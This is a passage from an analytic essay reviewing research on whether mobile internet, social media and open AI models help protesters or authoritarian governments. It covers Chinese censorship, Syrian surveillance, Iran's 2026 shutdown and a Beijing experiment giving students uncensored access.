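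### Mobile internet and trust in government

VK's failure to turn Russians against their government was unusual for the internet. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile technology fast enough for ordinary web use, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, people approved of their government less as 3G reached their region, partly because they learned of real corruption. After the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G.

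The loss of confidence appeared only where the government did not censor the internet. It was strongest where the government censored the traditional media but not the internet, as Malaysia did in Diamond's example of Malaysiakini. A competent censor can apparently prevent the loss of confidence even when people have internet access.

A government can also lose approval without its people becoming freer. In Europe, according to the version published in 2021, 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and helped anti-establishment populist parties, but not other opposition parties. Guriev and colleagues measured what people thought of their governments, and people can strongly disapprove of a government without protesting against it.

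### Who came to Tahrir Square

Most people who argue about liberation technology have the Arab Spring in mind, but it is harder to study than Russia or the African food riots. The Egyptian protests were concentrated in a few places, above all Tahrir Square in Cairo, so researchers cannot compare hundreds of cities.

The sequence of events suggests that phones mattered. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohammed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials seized his goods. The next day someone used a phone to film a small crowd protesting outside the town hall. The video spread online, and Al-Jazeera television showed it repeatedly. President Ben Ali left the country on 14 January 2011. Protests began in Egypt on 25 January, and President Mubarak resigned on 11 February after a crackdown that killed almost a thousand people. Even here it is hard to credit one medium, because the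 Tunisian video may have reached far more people through Al-Jazeera than through the internet.

Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson surveyed about a thousand participants in the Tahrir protests and published the results in 2012. Most had first heard of the protests from someone they knew, in person, by phone or through Facebook. Those who used social media for news and discussion about them were considerably more likely to have come on the first day, when nobody knew how many others would turn up. This supports Lohmann's idea of an information cascade.

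But the survey included only people who protested, so while it can show that Facebook users came earlier, it cannot show that they would have stayed at home without Facebook. The sample was also not random, because the interviewers found people partly through other participants. Early protesters may also have been younger, richer and more political to begin with.

The Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. In a 2014 article, Navid Hassanpour argued that this made the unrest worse. He wrote that the shutdown alerted people who had taken no interest in politics, forced Cairenes to go outside to find out what was happening, and scattered the protests over more of the city, which stretched the police. If he is right, a network can also keep people at home by letting them follow events from there.

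But 28 January was a Friday, and activists had already called a "Friday of Anger" for that day. Noon prayers brought people together at mosques all over Cairo, so the protests might have been large and scattered even if the phones had stayed on. We can't tell from one shutdown in one city whether the shutdown or the Friday gatherings had this effect, but the shutdown didn't keep Mubarak in power.

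Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and Ahmed Tahoun used share prices to study whether the protests changed who held power. According to Enikolopov and colleagues' summary of the 2017 study, bigger crowds in Tahrir Square went with lower returns for politically connected companies, as though investors expected those companies to lose some of their privileges. Twitter activity came before the crowds but had no effect on share prices separate from that of the protests.

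### Egypt, Tunisia and Syria since 2011

Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood as president in 2012. A year later, the army removed Morsi after enormous protests against him. Its commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, has been president since 2014 and has run a government at least as repressive as Mubarak's. People used much the same tools to organise against both Mubarak and Morsi, and the campaign against Morsi helped to bring the generals back.

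Tunisia did much better for a decade. It adopted a democratic constitution in 2014 and held competitive elections. Then in July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and a year later he pushed through a constitution that gave the presidency far more power. Saied won a second term in 2024 while prominent opponents were in prison.

In Syria the government answered protests with mass violence, and the uprising became a civil war that killed several hundred thousand people. An armed rebel offensive overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the rebels' leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then headed an interim government. Assad fell nearly fourteen years after the first demonstrations, so it is hard to credit Facebook with his overthrow.

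Protesters in all three countries had phones and social media, so these can't explain why the results differed so much. The armies' actions explain more. Tunisia's army would not defend Ben Ali, Egypt's gave up Mubarak and kept its own power, and the core of Syria's fought for Assad. Organisations that existed before the internet mattered too. When Tunisia's transition nearly collapsed in 2013, the national trade union federation and three other civic groups brokered an agreement between the parties. Egypt had no independent body with similar influence to mediate between the Brotherhood and the army.

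### Why a crowd that gathers quickly may not last

Tufekci, who had been in Tahrir Square and later at the Gezi Park protests in Istanbul, developed a theory from this difference. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) she compared recent protests with the 1963 March on Washington, whose organisers spent months arranging transport, food and a sound system for about a quarter of a million people. That work taught them to make decisions together and trust one another, skills they could use again. Politicians could also see that anyone able to organise such a march could presumably organise voters or a boycott.

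Today a movement can draw a crowd of the same size in days, so Tufekci argues that a government can infer less from the crowd about the movement's strength. When the situation changes, the movement has no accepted way to choose new tactics or negotiators, so it tends to repeat whatever worked at first. She calls this a tactical freeze. At Gezi Park in 2013, the protesters ran a kitchen, a library and a clinic, but had no agreed representatives when the government wanted to talk.

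Tufekci's argument is better than Gladwell's. She argues that online tools let organisers skip dull work whose purpose nobody noticed until people stopped doing it. She doesn't say that people who organise online lack courage or commitment.

Figures on success fit the theory but don't prove it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who counts nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, reported in 2020 that about 65 percent of those in the 1990s succeeded, compared with fewer than 34 percent since 2010. Chenoweth thought reliance on digital organising was one cause, along with smaller crowds at the peak of a campaign and governments that had learned how to respond. Nobody has separated these causes using a method as good as the lightning or VK instrument.

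Another objection is that the success rate could fall even if phones harmed no campaign and added a few victories. If phones make protest easier, some campaigns will begin that otherwise would not have, and those are probably weaker, which would lower the rate.

Egypt is a difficult case for Tufekci's argument too. The Muslim Brotherhood had been organising for eighty years and had members, money, discipline and a record of winning elections, but the army still crushed it. Slow organising may be necessary for lasting success, but it isn't sufficient. Under a dictatorship, it also gives the police months to find the organisers, while a movement without leaders is hard to stop by arresting a few people.

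Protests in 2025 provided evidence for both sides. In September, Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, the police killed 19 people on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the second. Protesters then debated possible successors on the chat service Discord, and a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister with their backing. The protesters had no formal leaders but agreed on a candidate within days, which one would not expect from Tufekci's account. In Madagascar, young people organised protests online over water and power cuts, and the protests drove out the president in October. An army unit that had joined the protesters then took power, much as the army did in Egypt.

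These two cases show that speed is sometimes enough to remove a leader, but not how often such protests succeed, since they made headlines because governments fell. Deciding who governs after a leader falls usually takes an institution, and in many countries the strongest one is the army.

### How much carries over to AI

Much of what economists measured does not apply to an open-weight model on a laptop, which does not by itself connect people to news or to one another as a phone signal did. This is an inference, since nobody has done a comparable study of AI and protest.

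The Russian result applies least to open models, because the effect seems to have come entirely from coordination. VK helped people find others who were willing to march, and a user can't learn from a model running alone whether anyone else is coming. In Africa, perhaps half of the effect came from information, but only part of that applies to open models. Phone users there seem to have learned that the economy was getting worse, and a downloaded model has no information about events after its training unless it can search the internet. It could still explain what a new law means or how activists elsewhere organised a strike, which may be valuable, but these studies did not measure the effect of that kind of information.

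Supporters of open models have a good reply, which is that AI helps activists mainly by doing work for them. The typical beneficiary in Gladstein's July essay is a pro-democracy group in Turkey with twenty employees, whose AI system drafts its annual report and donor reports from meeting transcripts and weekly updates. Governments already have staff for such work, and dissidents mostly don't. Agents can also build the connecting tools that a model on its own lacks. None of the phone studies tested anything like this, so they aren't evidence against it.

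If Tufekci is right that a group learns to act together by doing tedious work together, a group that hands the work to an agent may get it done without learning to act together. But a small organisation that spends half its week on paperwork has less time to recruit and train members. I don't know which effect would be larger. It probably depends on which work the agent takes over, since arranging buses for a march builds more solidarity than formatting a donor report.

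### What the Human Rights Foundation's training achieved

The closest thing to evidence on activists and AI agents comes from the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein's employer. In 2026 it began running "Agent Camps", multi-day, in-person courses that teach activists to use agents. In its newsletter, the foundation calls the camps one of its proudest achievements.

In May, eight activists from countries including Nicaragua, Rwanda and Venezuela spent three days at a camp in San Diego. They learned to run open-source agents for coding and personal tasks, and then went to Nashville to lead teams of developers in a weekend hackathon, a contest to build software quickly. *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026), the foundation's press release, describes the three winning projects:

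- Tarkus helps trainers to run workshops on nonviolent resistance. It produces lessons and case studies, and an agent tells the trainer where participants seem confused or distressed.
- Zuka gives a dissident an invented face, voice and name for publishing videos, which go out over Nostr, a network of independent servers that no single government can shut down.
- Roshan is a tutor for girls whom a government bars from school. It works offline, and was still in testing. Its team leader, Roya Mahboob, planned to offer it to her network of 2,000 students in Afghanistan.

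These projects are sensible, and two are relevant to the problems above. Zuka relies on a network to connect people because a model can't do that alone. Tarkus teaches strategy, which is close to what Tufekci thinks movements that form quickly lack, and it leaves building trust to a human trainer.

The foundation reports that activists built projects quickly. Gladstein writes that agents let dissidents do in minutes or hours what used to take weeks or months, and for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. He gives no measurements to support these figures. The hackathon's judges scored the size of the problem, the use of AI and the technical quality, so a project could win before any activist had used it.

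The foundation measured no outcome against a comparison group. Its closest evidence is that team leaders at its first hackathon, in January, could only guide the developers, while those in May wrote a good deal of the code themselves. The foundation credits better AI tools, but the training may also have helped, and with a handful of people at each event, the two effects can't be separated. Its system also lets activists choose between a leading closed model and a privately hosted one, so even a clear improvement would not show how much open weights contributed.

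A better test would not be difficult to run. If more activists apply than a camp can take, the foundation could choose randomly among qualified applicants and, six months later, compare those who attended with those still waiting. It could count how many people used what they built, how much staff time they saved, and whether anyone was arrested because of something the agent exposed. Eight people would be far too few, but several camps together might be enough.

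## How did governments turn the same networks into means of control?

China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, has always had gaps. Anyone who pays for a VPN can read the sites it blocks, and ordinary people rarely get into trouble for doing so. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that the gaps suit the government, because a filter that deters most people serves it better than a perfect one would.

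Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they write or read. Friction acts like a tax on information, making it slower, more expensive or more tedious to get. Flooding buries information under other material. China uses fear fairly sparingly, mostly against journalists, activists and entertainers with large audiences.

Censorship that relies on fear has to be visible, because people must know the rule and when they have broken it, but visible censorship annoys them. Roberts compared pairs of similar users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had deleted. The users whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. In another experiment, people who encountered a simulated block page tried harder to read about the topic and afterwards supported internet regulation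 less.

### Filtering

A person who wants to get past the filter has to find a VPN, pay for it and perhaps read instructions in a foreign language. These obstacles are small, but they can deter people who have plenty else to read. In a 2015 survey of Chinese city dwellers, only 5 percent had ever bypassed the filter. About 60 percent had used the internet, and roughly half of those knew that the filter existed and could be bypassed, so about five in six of the people who knew had never done so. Those who hadn't tried cited inconvenience, not knowing how or having no reason to, and seldom mentioned fear.

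In 2014, about 1.7 percent of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter each day, compared with 0.2 percent in mainland China, where it was blocked. The difficulty of getting around the block probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because mainland users also had Weibo, a similar Chinese service.

Filtering works badly when people urgently want news, or when the government blocks something they already use. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many people got around the firewall for the first time, Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*. They soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political sites, according to *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an article from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre. Zuckerman's cute cat theory predicts this. A government can avoid the problem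 by blocking a foreign service before many citizens depend on it.

The filter also separates the people who get past it from the wider public they would need to persuade. These people tend to be young, politically aware and able to read English. Because there are so few of them, the police can watch and threaten them more easily.

### Pressure on platforms

The Great Firewall deals only with foreign sites. The government holds Chinese companies responsible for what people post on their sites, and it can fine or close a site that ignores its guidelines. A single site may employ up to 1,000 censors. Many observers assumed that these censors mainly deleted criticism of the government.

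In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied censorship in China by downloading posts before the censors reached them. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, drew a random sample of 127,283, and checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts, usually within a day.

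The researchers then looked for bursts, when far more people than usual discussed a topic, and traced each of the 87 bursts to an event. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during each burst with the share deleted at other times. The share rose by an average of 27 percentage points for events that had brought crowds together or might do so, such as a riot by migrant workers. It fell by an average of 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news. During a protest, censors removed posts supporting the government as well as posts opposing it. They also removed pornography and criticism of the censors.

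One heavily censored event was a non-political rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A rumour had spread there that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation. The rumour criticised no one, but it led a crowd to act without official permission.

For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, because observation could not show what happened to posts that software held back before publication. They randomly varied whether each post concerned a protest or similar event, and whether it supported the government. Posts about such events were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored. Whether a post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference, even when it named particular leaders.

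The researchers also built a social media site, open only to their own team, and asked the software company's support staff how to comply with the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors at companies across the country. Companies needed so many people because the software was poor. Two-thirds of the 100 sites reviewed some posts automatically, and they held back 40 percent of all the posts the researchers submitted. The software apparently relied on keywords, which were little help in finding posts about protest. It held back slightly more posts that praised the government than posts that attacked it.

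Censorship that relies on people is weaker at weekends. Fewer censors are working, so posts written on a Friday survive longer, and Roberts found that discussion of sensitive weekend events also lasts longer.

These results support Shirky's view that the Chinese government feared people acting together more than it feared their opinions. They also fit Zheng's idea that leaders learn from complaints. But *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts the collective-action account with research that concluded the Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. Both could be right if the government gives newspapers and platforms different orders. The evidence from King and colleagues also dates from 2011 and 2013, before and just after Xi Jinping became president, and censors may have become less tolerant of criticism since then.

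### Flooding

Chinese officials have long hired people, or ordered government employees, to post comments while posing as ordinary citizens. Readers may notice that a post is missing, but they cannot tell that an official wrote the cheerful one in its place. Journalists and most scholars believed that these commenters argued with the government's critics.

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from the emails. Most were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and expressions of gratitude, and hardly any were arguments. The posts came in coordinated bursts.

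The researchers then found accounts elsewhere that behaved similarly, and checked their guesses by sending the owners a friendly message asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of people the emails had exposed and 19 percent of a random group of other users.

Their best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, is less reliable. They estimated 154,216 posts for Zhanggong district, or 0.531 per internet user, applied that rate to all of Jiangxi, and then applied Jiangxi's rate to China's 618 million internet users. But they used about 20 million internet users to calculate Jiangxi's total posts and 14.7 million to convert that total back into a rate, which raised the rate to 0.7255. Using 0.531 throughout would give about 328 million posts for China, and that estimate still assumes that Zhanggong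 is typical.

Flooding costs a government little if its employees do it as part of their jobs, and it doesn't provoke people as a block page does. But it may have very little effect. King and colleagues could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone, and people who badly want news of a disaster may scroll past the slogans.

### Surveillance and killing in Syria

A government that leaves the network on can use it to identify its opponents. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government used commercial spyware and detained people to get their Facebook and Twitter passwords. The political scientist Anita Gohdes argued that such surveillance affects whom a government kills, because reading what people write lets it pick out particular activists. When a government cuts an area off from the network, she argued, it knows less about who is there and is more likely to attack everyone.

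*Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) tested this using records of killings from groups that documented the Syrian war. Software trained on hand-sorted examples separated targeted killings, such as the execution of a particular person, from untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. Gohdes then compared Syria's governorates, or provinces, by their level of internet access at the time. In early results from a conference talk (Gohdes, 2014), one in four killings was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access. A higher share of targeted killings doesn't mean that people with internet access were in more danger overall.

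Much the same pattern could have appeared even if nobody was reading anyone's messages. The government could bomb rebel areas but could not easily arrest people there, so it had reason to cut those areas off. However, Gohdes reports in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had forces on the ground, as one would expect if online surveillance was replacing local informers. This makes her explanation more likely, though the evidence is still a correlation from one war.

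If Gohdes is right, a government that wants to spy on people has to leave them able to communicate, because a shutdown would deprive it of a source of information about them.

### The effect on protest

In *The internet and political protest in autocracies*, Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød compared cities in more than 60 autocratic countries to study whether more internet use goes with more protest. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), they found that wider internet access made protests less likely to start, but helped protests that had already started to continue and spread to other places.

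This makes sense if control works best in quiet times. Friction keeps people away from political news while they have no pressing need for it, and surveillance lets the police find organisers early. Once a crowd is in the street, people want information badly enough to look for it, and there are too many protesters to arrest.

But Weidmann and Rød had nothing comparable to the lightning data in the African study to isolate the effect of the internet. Kris Ruijgrok, who studied more than 130 countries between 1990 and 2013, found more protest in autocracies where more people were online. The African and Russian studies also found that networks could increase protest. For now, the evidence is stronger that the internet helps protests once they have begun than that it prevents them.

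In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann found that the governments most determined to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. This counts against the theory that the dictator's dilemma makes rulers reluctant to accept it. They also found no effect on moves towards democracy in the internet's first two decades.

### Who sold the equipment

Few governments build all this themselves. In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, supplied an Iranian telephone company with a centre for monitoring calls. During the protests of June 2009, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the system could also inspect internet traffic. The company denied this and said it had provided only the ability to intercept local calls, which European governments also require of their phone companies. That was a reasonable answer to the technical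 accusation, but Iranians had no independent court to decide when the police could listen.

US companies have also long supplied components of China's surveillance system, according to a 2025 investigation that Kerley mentions. China now sells such systems itself. In September 2025 rights groups and reporters published an analysis of leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that offered foreign governments "a commercialized version of the Great Firewall", in a phrase Kerley quotes. They identified Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar among its customers. One of its investors was Fang Binxing, the computer scientist who designed much of China's Great Firewall. Students threw shoes at Fang in 2011, and King and colleagues list the incident among the topics that Chinese censors suppressed most heavily.

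A government can buy in months a packaged firewall of the kind China took many years to develop, but the firewall is only part of China's system. The purchase doesn't include tens of thousands of trained censors or popular domestic platforms that obey the government's orders. If citizens already rely on foreign services, blocking them also risks the kind of reaction that followed the Instagram block.

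Gohdes recommends paying special attention to export rules for spyware and filtering software. Such rules might have stopped Nokia Siemens, but they can do little about a Chinese supplier unless the Chinese government wants to restrain it.

### Shutdown

Turning the network off is the crudest method. How easily a government can do it depends partly on how many companies connect the country to the rest of the world. In 2011 Syria depended mainly on one state-owned provider, and Iran's traffic still passes through two bodies that control its connection abroad. A shutdown harms business and the government's own surveillance, and it may also alert people to a crisis they had been ignoring, as Hassanpour argued about Egypt.

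According to the digital-rights group EFF, an early study by Gohdes found that killings by the Syrian state rose just before and during nationwide internet shutdowns between 2011 and 2013. The government may have wanted to hide massacres. Gohdes tested this by estimating how many deaths had gone unrecorded, and found no systematic increase in unrecorded deaths on days without internet. Either the government had another purpose, such as disrupting the rebels during an offensive, or it tried to hide the killings and failed. By contrast, Gohdes concludes that Iran shut down the internet for about a week in November 2019 to cover up violence by the security forces, and to frighten witnesses into keeping quiet even after the connection returned.

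Iran did the same on a larger scale on 8 January 2026, when the government cut the country off from the internet eleven days after nationwide protests began. Connectivity fell to about 1 percent of its usual level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Security forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown. The shutdown was still in effect when the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026) came out on 26 January.

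Some Iranians still had satellite internet. A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects through a satellite to a ground station in another country, bypassing the Iranian network. It can carry video, which makes it the best way to get evidence out. But terminals are expensive and illegal in Iran, the police can search for dishes, and users reported heavy interference in January. By most estimates, Iran had tens of thousands of terminals for about 90 million people. A witness who could reach one might send out footage, but most families had no access to one to find out whether a relative was alive.

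Bitchat, a free messaging app, has almost the opposite strengths. It uses Bluetooth, the short-range radio in ordinary phones, to relay encrypted messages between nearby phones, forming a mesh that can carry a message across a crowd or a neighbourhood without the internet. The foundation reports that use in Iran more than tripled during the shutdown, but without knowing how many people used it before, that could mean many users or very few. Before Uganda's government cut the internet on the eve of the January election, the opposition leader Bobi Wine urged people to install the app, and hundreds of thousands did.

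The timing matters because people can't easily download an app after a shutdown has begun. Even with the app, someone in Tehran can't reach a cousin in Shiraz or a newspaper in London unless an unbroken chain of phones, or somebody with an internet connection, relays the message. Security is another worry because Bitchat is "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the program from plain-language instructions. In the same newsletter, the foundation warns against relying on AI to design or check security, and recommends that experienced developers review any tool meant for dangerous places.

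The shutdown also made it harder to tell real footage from fake. Iranian state media accounts spread videos of supposed pro-government rallies, and many viewers suspected the videos had been edited with AI. Accounts abroad, both for and against the government, shared AI-generated images. Few Iranians could post what they saw, so viewers had less genuine footage to compare with these videos and images.

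### Will states again be slow to catch up?

MacKinnon wrote in 2010 that activists might have won some early skirmishes, but that governments were learning quickly. Later events mostly supported her view. The social network VK helped Russians protest in 2011, which the government hadn't expected. By 2014 its founder, Pavel Durov, had lost control of the company to owners friendly to the Kremlin. In 2009 Iran slowed its internet and blocked text messages. By 2019 it could cut most foreign traffic for a week while keeping some domestic services running.

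The delay arises because people can start using an app on the day it appears, while a ministry first has to notice the danger, then write rules, buy equipment and train staff. Once leaders take an interest, officials can move fast. In February 2014 Xi called for better "guidance" of online opinion. The suspected propagandists whom King and colleagues identified outside the leaked emails had been creating an average of 19 accounts a month. They created 41 in the month after the speech and 174 the next month.

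Not every government was slow to respond. China was filtering the web before most of its people had used it, and Rød and Weidmann's findings suggest that other controlling governments were not unprepared either.

States clearly had powerful AI surveillance before activists had comparable tools. They already had the cameras, identity records and police. Kerley reports that Iran uses facial recognition to enforce the wearing of the hijab and that Russia uses it to find men avoiding the war. According to an Associated Press investigation summarised by the Human Rights Foundation, police in Nepal detain Tibetan refugees whom Chinese prediction software marks as likely protesters. By contrast, Gladstein says AI agents became useful to activists in January 2026. Anti-corruption groups in Peru, Brazil and Ukraine used AI to search public documents several years before ChatGPT, according to Kerley,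 but activists had nothing comparable to a national camera network.

Activists could still have a period of advantage with language models and agents, which are a different technology from facial recognition. A few programmers can now build a tool in a weekend, while Egypt's government, according to the same newsletter, was only announcing plans in January 2026 to use AI against "fake news". This is the best argument for expecting the old pattern to return, and it applies equally to open and closed models.

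The best argument against it comes from the Chinese censorship studies, though applying them to AI is an inference. In 2013 King and colleagues wrote that no known software could judge posts nearly as accurately as China's human censors. A language model can read every post and distinguish those about a riot in a town from those about its lychee harvest, which they thought required human readers. For China that would mostly save wages. A poorer dictatorship that could never have hired 50,000 censors would gain a new ability, and if it can buy the software ready-made, as Geedge's customers bought their firewall, it may not need ten years to catch up.

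## Does uncensored access change minds, and do open models provide it?

In an experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, hardly any students in Beijing read uncensored news until the researchers paid them to try it, but reading it changed their political views. The experiment is the best test so far of the optimists' assumption that people will use uncensored access once they have it.

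### The Beijing experiment

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, describe how they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015. Most attended what the economists call the most liberal university in China. The invitation described a study of students' attitudes in an age of globalisation and didn't mention censorship. It turned out that 331 of the students already used a circumvention tool, and the economists followed them only for comparison. They divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

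| Students | Free circumvention tool | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | No | No |
| 328 | No | Yes |
| 313 | Yes | No |
| 650 | Yes | Yes |

The tool was a fast commercial service that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Students in the last two groups had it free for 18 months. They knew that the service logged their browsing, which let the economists see which foreign sites they visited. Surveys at the start, after about six months and at the end measured what all the students knew and thought. The last survey, in April 2017, reached 1,372 of the original 1,807 students.

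The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, newsletters introduced students to blocked sites and pointed out that foreign and Chinese media often report sensitive events differently. For the next two, the newsletters contained quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. One question was what share of China's underground water was polluted, and the answer was on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which is free to read but blocked in China. The newsletters by themselves made almost no difference to the opinions of the 328 students who received them without the tool.

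Among students who got the tool without encouragement, only 55 percent activated it. Of the students who won a video-streaming account at the same time, 86 percent activated that within a week, so a general indifference to free offers doesn't explain the low uptake. Active users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but almost no time on blocked news sites. Chen and Yang couldn't see what these students read on social media because it is encrypted. But if the students had been following censored news there, their total time on foreign sites would probably have risen in weeks with more of it, and it did not.

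The first newsletters had little effect on what students read, so the main obstacle was probably not that students didn't know foreign news sites existed. The quizzes did increase reading, and students kept reading after the payments stopped. The lasting increase was 3.4 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, averaged over everyone offered both the tool and the encouragement, including those who never activated the tool. The newspaper's paying subscribers in America averaged only about 13 minutes a week. Students also read much more when there was censored news to find. In the week of the Panama Papers, their time on the site was 157 percent above average.

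Fear doesn't seem to have kept the students away from foreign news, since a $2.50 reward is unlikely to persuade someone to take a political risk. Most of them also used the tool to look at pornography at least once, despite the logging. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already read. The surveys support this, since students who had read foreign news came to value and trust it more. Habit may also have played a part, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

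### What the students learned, and what they did about it

At the end of the experiment, students who had received both the tool and the encouragement answered about 0.9 more questions correctly, out of seven on recent censored events. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the past decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Hardly anyone claimed to know of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the economists had made up to catch bluffing.

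The students' trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, or 21 percent. They were also more likely to think that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change. These are large effects for a few minutes of reading a week, though they are self-reported. Chen and Yang checked for self-censorship by letting a random half of the students answer one sensitive question in a way that hid individual replies. About 70 percent of that half would not say that they completely trusted the central government, almost exactly the same share as among students who were asked directly.

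Reading uncensored news made some of the students' forecasts less accurate than those of students who had read less of it. Their forecasts became too pessimistic about Chinese share prices and too optimistic about American economic growth.

Uncensored access did not make the students activists either. They talked about politics more but were no more likely to report taking part in protests. The clearest change in their plans was that more of them intended to apply to graduate school abroad. The share was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21 percent among other students, and a government might be content to see its critics leave.

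When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent of these students paid to renew it at a discount, and 52 percent expected to keep some circumvention tool. Nearly 21 percent of the students who had received the tool without encouragement also paid to renew. This second group had hardly looked at foreign news, so they presumably wanted to keep Google and entertainment.

The news did not spread far. The students lived four to a room, and if one of them learned of a censored event from foreign news, a roommate became about 12 percentage points more likely to know of it. This may be because people don't tell their friends very much, rather than because the students were afraid to talk about politics. An earlier study found that Harvard students passed on politically neutral information at a similar rate, about 10 percent.

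Chen and Yang used these estimates to simulate giving every student at the universities free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only 3 percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, it would rise by another 30 points, to 98 percent. The simulation assumes that the government would do nothing as whole universities started reading the *New York Times*, though Chen and Yang accept that it might well crack down.

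The students were also far from typical. They might respond more than other Chinese people because they were clever, well informed and at ease with technology, or less because many came from families that do well under the present system. Yang told the American Economic Association, whose journal published the study in 2019, that opponents of censorship "need to tell people where to look."

### How a block on Instagram created demand

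China's government once created demand for uncensored access by blocking Instagram. It blocked the photo-sharing service on 29 September 2014, three days after protesters began a sit-in in Hong Kong, apparently to keep pictures of the protests out of the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, inferred what users did next from posts tagged with a location in mainland China, since anyone who posted from there after the block must have been using a VPN or a similar tool.

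The number of people posting on Instagram each day fell by about half, so the block achieved much of what the government wanted. But 53 percent kept posting. The app VPN Express rose overnight from 1,229th to 6th among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got around the firewall to keep using Instagram, though some of them already had a VPN.

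The same VPN opened everything else on the government's blacklist. New Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Nearly 80 percent of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or sports stars, and only 1 percent of their first ten posts mentioned Hong Kong politics. By their second day, however, they mentioned it about as often as established users did.

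Blocked political pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia also had about 160,000 more views on 29 September than in the week before. The next day, views rose most for pages that long-standing VPN users had probably read years earlier, including the list of websites that China blocks and the page on the man who stood in front of the tank in 1989. Most of the Beijing students in MacKinnon's example could not recognise that man. Wikipedia's figures don't show which country the readers were in, but the timing is consistent with new readers from mainland China.

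Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It depends only on people wanting to keep a habit, not on anger at censorship or an interest in politics. Hobbs and Roberts expect it when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace, and the government seldom punishes people for getting round the block. A government can avoid the effect by acting gradually, as China did when it slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely. China also made VPNs harder to use within months of blocking Instagram.

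### Why the two findings fit together

In Beijing, economists gave free uncensored access to people who had no particular reason to want it, and little changed. When Instagram was blocked, its users had a strong reason to get around the filter and did so themselves. The Open Technology Fund, a US-funded organisation that supports circumvention tools, points out that they could have installed a VPN at any time before the block. In both cases, what people were used to reading mattered more than their ability to get past the filter.

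The findings still seem to conflict, because Instagram's users moved on to politics while the Beijing students who had only the tool did not. Scale partly explains the difference. Even if each of the 160,000 extra Wikipedia views came from a different person, that would be only 2 percent of the lower estimate of 8 million. A change that small would be almost invisible among 313 students, but it matters in a country the size of China.

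Timing probably explains some of the rest. The Instagram block came during a nearby political crisis, when people had an urgent reason to look for information. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found a similar pattern during the pandemic.

If open models work the same way, which is an inference, free access to one will not by itself make people better informed about politics. Someone who has never wondered about 1989 won't ask a model about it. This matters less for the dissident in Gladstein's essay, who already knows what she wants to ask. For everyone else, a chatbot may have an advantage over a foreign newspaper, because people already use chatbots for homework and travel plans. A question about a holiday in Beijing could lead to one about Tiananmen Square, much as Instagram led to Wikipedia, but this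 helps only if the model gives an honest answer.

### Censorship inside the model

A firewall blocks users from reaching information, and nearly all of the students in Chen and Yang's study knew that China censored the internet. A model can also be trained to leave information out, and its answers still sound as confident as usual.

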